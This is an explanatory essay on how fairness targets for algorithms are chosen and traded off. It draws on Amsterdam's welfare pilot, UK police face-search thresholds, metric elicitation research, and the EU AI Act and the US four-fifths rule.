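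Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager had wanted to continue testing for about another year. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

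Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. The pilot doesn't show which process was fairer, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective, and it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis for the journalists.

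### The threshold for police face searches

UK police use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photos. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the system returns the photos that resemble it most. A threshold sets how similar a photo must be to be returned. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

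The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an official test of the algorithm. The laboratory used images of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers from six groups defined by sex and ethnicity. It measured how often the system found a person who was in the database, and how often it returned somebody when the person was not:

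| Threshold | Found: Asian | Found: Black | Found: White | False match: Asian | False match: Black | False match: White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

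At low thresholds, the groups differ in false matches. At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false matches, but the system finds Asian people 11 percentage points more often than black people. At 0.85 both gaps are under 3 points, so a builder could meet a 3-point limit on both for these images.

Whether the disparity is measured as a ratio or a difference changes which setting looks fairer. At 0.80, searches for black women gave a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women, a ratio of almost 100 and a difference of 9.8 points. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of about 5 and a difference of 56.7 points. A regulator who limited only the ratio would prefer 0.70, even though it gave more false matches for both groups.

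A false match puts the people whose custody photos are returned at risk, since they may become suspects. Applying a threshold of 0.70 raised black women's share of the wrong top-ranked candidates from 20% to 37%. But only about a third of these searches then returned anyone, so the chance that a search put a black woman at the top fell from 20% to about 13%. Every group had fewer false matches with the threshold, although the remaining ones were distributed more unequally.

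### A higher threshold, reversed within a month

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

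At 25,000 searches a month, the number with a potential match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The figures don't separate correct matches from false ones, which a higher threshold is meant to remove, so they don't show how many of the 10,500 searches would have given the police a useful lead. The loss of correct matches was probably greater than in the laboratory's test, though. The volunteers' photos were mostly clear, while images from real investigations are often poor, and a poor image of the right person is more likely to score below the threshold.

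The authorities refused to tell the journalists which threshold is in use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches are large.

The official defence is that people check every result. A trained user and an investigating officer must each compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match. The ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had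 told it about the bias earlier.

A police inspectorate report in November 2026 gave reasons to doubt the human checks on facial recognition matches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match is intelligence and not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

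A better algorithm may remove much of the conflict. The police were using an old version of the software, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear improvements in the same company's later versions. The Home Office has also bought another company's software, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

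A system can meet a standard of "no significant differences" even when a real difference exists, especially if the test is small. In the test of the old algorithm at 0.85, which included only 60 black women, searches for black women gave a false match 1.2% of the time and searches for white women never did. The National Physical Laboratory still judged the variation at that threshold not statistically significant. With 25,000 searches a month and a database about a hundred times larger than the test's, a difference too small for the test to detect could still affect many people.

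## How people, organisations and laws choose the targets

Amsterdam officials chose a fairness measure before their welfare pilot, and British police chiefs reversed a change to a face-search threshold after forces complained about losing leads. Both groups had to decide how much of one benefit to give up for another. Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to make that choice, but these can still produce targets that no model can meet at the same time.

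### From the purpose to the numbers

In his book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, divides the choice of targets into four questions. The first is whether anyone should build the system. If so, the other three are which properties matter for it, which metrics should measure them, and what range of values is acceptable for each metric.

In a 2023 interview with the podcast ACM ByteCast, Varshney said that many engineers can meet a requirement once they have it, but that setting the right requirements is the hard part. He advised teams to spend a lot of time on the goal, the reasons for pursuing it and the measure of success, and to include people with varied life experience, who are better at recognising harms.

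Amsterdam's Participation Council was raising the first question when it asked the city to stop, while the city's answer concerned metrics and ranges.

When different parties each set one target, the targets may be impossible to meet together. Suppose four parties each propose one range for the running example. A judge wants precision gaps of at most 5 points, a defence lawyer wants the same limit on gaps in false positive rates, a victims' group wants it for false negative rates, and the agency wants a true positive rate of at least 70% in both groups. Each range is easy to meet alone, but under the three gap limits this score can reach a true positive rate of only about 51% in both groups. If the four parties never see that calculation, they will learn of the conflict only when training fails.

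A builder can avoid this by working out what the score can reach first, and then asking people to choose among attainable options.

### Recovering weights from comparisons

In metric elicitation, a method of this kind, people compare two models at a time and say which they prefer, and an algorithm infers from their answers how much weight they put on each kind of error. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried it with ten people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, using a cancer test as the example.

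They assumed that each person values a test according to

value = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP,

where TN and TP are the true negatives and true positives as shares of all patients, and a is the unknown weight. As with the burden of proof in a trial, the weights on the two errors fix the best threshold. Here that threshold is a itself, so the algorithm can find the weight by searching for the threshold the person prefers.

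The search starts with five thresholds: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The participant compares the results of each of the four neighbouring pairs, and the algorithm keeps the half of the range around the favourite, then repeats the process inside that half. Ali and colleagues stopped once the range was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. Participants saw two diagrams side by side, each showing what would happen to 100 patients, but never saw the thresholds.

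These are the weights that came out:

| Participants | Weight on true negatives | Missed cancer compared with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 times as bad |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 times as bad |
| 3 | 0.141 | 6 times as bad |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2 times as bad |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 times as bad |

Each participant then made 15 more comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The recovered weights predicted 91% of the answers on average, and from 73% to 100% depending on the person. Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare this with. Assuming that everyone considers a missed cancer six times as bad might have predicted most of the answers too.

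The follow-up interviews are better evidence for the approach. Every participant knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two diagrams than to give a number. They also wanted to see true positive rates and to know more about what each mistake would mean for a patient.

All ten participants were between 25 and 28 and had degrees, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. The weights are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The test data covered about 350 patients, so two thresholds that differ by 0.03 may give results that differ by only a patient or two, or not at all.

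The weights also do not carry over to other decisions. A threshold of 0.14 would flag everybody in the running example, where the lowest score is 0.2. That may be reasonable when a flag leads to a second scan, but in a court it would mean treating every defendant as high risk.

### Adding the gaps between groups

The cancer study left out groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had already extended the method to cover them. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, they assume that a person judges a model by a cost:

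cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × gap in FPR + b₂ × gap in FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates for everyone, and the gaps are the absolute differences in these rates between the groups. The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each type of error is, b₁ and b₂ represent how bad each gap is, and λ represents how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

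A gap is an absolute value, so its effect on the cost changes direction when the other group becomes worse off. A simple search cannot handle that. Hiranandani and colleagues get round it by choosing pairs of models for which the direction never changes:

1. Both groups have the same error rates in every model on offer. The gaps are then zero, so the answers reveal only a₁ and a₂.
2. One group gets a trivial rule, such as flagging everyone, while the other group's rule varies. The trivial rule has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%, so it is always clear which group has the higher rate. After a second run with the opposite trivial rule, the algorithm can separate b₁ and b₂ from the error weights it already has.
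3. One group gets decisions by coin flip, and the other gets a rule whose rates are all at least as high as those of the coin flip. A last search finds λ.

A person's choice between two rules in the running example can narrow down their λ. Suppose they give both errors equal weight and both gaps equal weight. The plain threshold has overall error rates of 11.9% and 31.7%, which total 43.6 points, and gaps of 14.1 and 30 points, which total 44.1. The most accurate rule with equal error rates has no gaps, but its error rates of 13.5% and 45.9% total 59.4 points. Moving to it removes 44.1 points of gap and adds 15.9 points of error, so someone who prefers it must have a λ above 15.9/(15.9 + 44.1), or about 0.26.

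The full procedure needs far more answers than that. By Hiranandani and colleagues' formula, two groups and a tolerance of 0.001 require about 550 comparisons, and five groups about 3,600, because every pair of groups has its own weights. Loosening the tolerance to 0.05 cuts the two-group figure to about 250. With only two outcomes, the builder could probably also skip some repeated passes in the search and need only about 80. A committee might manage 80 comparisons but is very unlikely to complete 3,600.

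Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people. For each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups, they made up 100 sets of weights, had a computer answer according to those weights, and recovered them closely. They then ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. The ranking by recovered weights almost matched the ranking by the true weights, and came closer to it than rankings by standard choices such as giving every error the same weight.

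This is good evidence that the search works if people think the way the formula assumes. But real people may find a gap of 2 points harmless and a gap of 20 outrageous, while the formula makes the second exactly ten times as bad as the first. The simulated answers always fit that assumption, so they couldn't test it. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) also reports a preliminary study with ten people, but that study too dealt only with the two kinds of error.

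The choice of pairs is another reason for doubt. In the first stage, Hiranandani and colleagues use only error rates that every group can reach, which they guarantee by staying inside a circle centred on the error rates of a coin flip. In the running example, the largest circle that fits has a radius of about 21 percentage points, so every rule people compare has a false positive rate between 29% and 71%. People would be choosing among poor rules, and the algorithm would apply their answers to much better ones.

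The formula also has no term for precision, so a judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing in every group cannot express this by answering these questions. The builder who wrote the formula already made part of the choice by leaving precision out.

### Weights or limits

Metric elicitation produces weights, while a specification consists of limits, and this difference affects whether all the targets can be met together. A builder with weights looks for the available model with the lowest weighted loss, and there always is one. The builder can then use that model's error rates and gaps as targets, which are certain to be compatible because the model already meets them.

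But weights don't guarantee anyone a minimum. In the example above, someone with a λ of 0.2 would choose the plain threshold over equal error rates, so half of the people in group B who have the outcome would go unflagged, compared with a fifth in group A. A limit on the gap would rule this out, however much accuracy was lost. People will want a limit if they regard equal treatment as a right, but will be content with a weight if they see it as one benefit among several.

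Varshney (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Safety and Teaming*, defines a harm as an unwanted outcome whose cost exceeds some threshold. Under this definition, people need to decide both what the costs are and when a cost becomes unacceptable.

### When several people choose

The ten participants in the cancer study disagreed by a factor of 17 about how bad a missed cancer is. A hospital that wanted one threshold would have to combine their answers, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the weights makes a missed cancer 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging the ratios in the last column of the table makes it about 10.5 times as bad, because the two people with the most extreme view raise the average.

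Majority voting is less sensitive to extremes. If each person likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, no other threshold can beat the middle favourite in a vote. Here the middle is between 0.125 and 0.141, which corresponds to counting a missed cancer as between six and seven times as bad as a false alarm.

With several targets there may be no winner at all. Take three decision rules from the running example: the plain threshold, the lottery that spares 230 people in group A, and the rule that flags 80 extra people in group B. Suppose the agency cares only about accuracy. The court cares about the precision gap and, if that is tied, about the false positive gap. A defendants' group cares only about the false positive gap. Their rankings are:

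| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Plain threshold | Extra flags in B | Lottery in A |
| Court | Lottery in A | Plain threshold | Extra flags in B |
| Defendants' group | Extra flags in B | Lottery in A | Plain threshold |

The lottery beats the plain threshold, the plain threshold beats the extra flags, and the extra flags beat the lottery, each by two votes to one. Because every rule loses to another, whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result.

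On ACM ByteCast, Varshney described another way to handle conflicting goals. In 2019 he and his colleagues built a system to play the video game Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. It learned one way of playing from people who avoided the ghosts, and another from maximising points. A third component chose between them according to the situation, and mostly picked the ghost-avoiding one when a ghost had Pac-Man cornered near a power pellet. Letting the situation decide makes sense for a game but is harder to defend for a court, where two defendants could reasonably object if different values governed their cases.

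### Which criterion the public prefers

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) surveyed lay people to find which definition best matches their idea of fairness. Demographic parity, or equal flagging rates, was the best match in both of the scenarios they used. They called the result perhaps surprising, since demographic parity is the simplest of the definitions.

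One possible explanation is that people pick what they understand. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which studied people who made decisions with the help of a model, used demographic parity as its fairness measure partly because earlier research had found it easier for lay people to understand. But Srivastava and colleagues got the same result after telling participants about the more complicated definitions and making those easier to apply, so ease of understanding probably doesn't fully explain the choice.

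This preference for equal rates is difficult for builders to act on, because demographic parity can greatly reduce accuracy when base rates differ. The finding does not show that people would accept that loss, or how large a gap in rates they would tolerate to avoid it. Two scenarios are also a narrow basis for a conclusion about fairness in general. I would treat the result as a reason to publish flagging rates, but not as a requirement to equalise them.

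People may also disagree because their values differ, and an average hides that. Varshney pointed to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. It found three clusters of countries with somewhat different preferences rather than a universal morality. A company that sells one model worldwide would have trouble finding one set of weights that suits all three clusters.

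### Combining the metrics or keeping them apart

An organisation still has to turn all of this into a decision about a particular model. Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, uses multi-criteria decision aiding for this. The general approach is to divide trustworthiness into attributes, measure each one, convert the measurements to a common scale and combine them.

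The method of combining scores affects how models compare. Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 for accuracy and 20 for robustness, and another scores 55 for both. A plain average gives each of them 55, although the first may be too fragile to use. If half of the total comes from the average and half from the lowest score, the first model gets 37.5 and the second still gets 55. Giving extra weight to the lowest score can stop a strength from hiding a weakness, but somebody has to decide in advance to do this.

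*Embracing Contradiction*, a 2025 position paper, argues against reducing conflicting metrics to a consistent set. It reasons that different metrics reflect different people's values and capture different sides of a vague idea such as fairness, so dropping some of them loses information. It also suggests that training a model on several conflicting metrics can keep it from fitting any one of them too closely, and calls for research into how much inconsistency is acceptable.

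This is sound advice about what to measure. Only someone who kept measuring the false omission rate, for example, would notice how much the lottery in group A raises it. Anyone using the advice to set requirements also needs the tolerances that the paper calls for, because a builder can report ten metrics but cannot expect a model to meet strict limits on all ten.

### What the rules require

Public rules mostly call for organisations to set targets but let them choose the numbers. According to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, trustworthiness characteristics involve trade-offs that organisations have to weigh in context. The framework calls for organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate, but it does not prescribe a level.

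The EU's AI Act is binding. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. Neither article sets numerical values. The technical documentation must also describe any trade-offs the provider made to comply.

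The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Those standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements a provider can test.

The best-known numerical threshold comes from American employment law. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so smaller differences can also count, and larger ones may not if few people are involved. An employer can also defend a test by showing that it is related to the job.

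The rule compares selection rates, so it is a loose form of demographic parity and conflicts with accuracy in the same way. Suppose the outcome in the running example is doing a job well, and an employer hires everyone it flags. With a perfect predictor, the employer would hire 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 64%, and would fail the rule. To reach 80%, it would have to hire at least 80 people in B who would not do the job well, or turn away even more people in A who would. Accuracy could then be no higher than 96%, so an employer that also required 97% accuracy could not meet both targets.

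The result also depends on whether the employer rejects or hires the people it flags. If it rejects them, the plain threshold selects 50% of A and 80% of B, a ratio of 62.5%. If it hires them, the same threshold selects 50% of A and 20% of B, a ratio of 40%.

The four-fifths rule helps enforce disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The order could not abolish the liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. Workers can also sue employers themselves.

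The regulators in Yaghini and colleagues' simulated regulation games started from a measured frontier of what models could achieve. The four-fifths rule is not based on such a measurement. It applies the same ratio to every job and applicant pool, regardless of the base rates or the quality of the employer's information, so each employer has to work out what else it can still require of the model.
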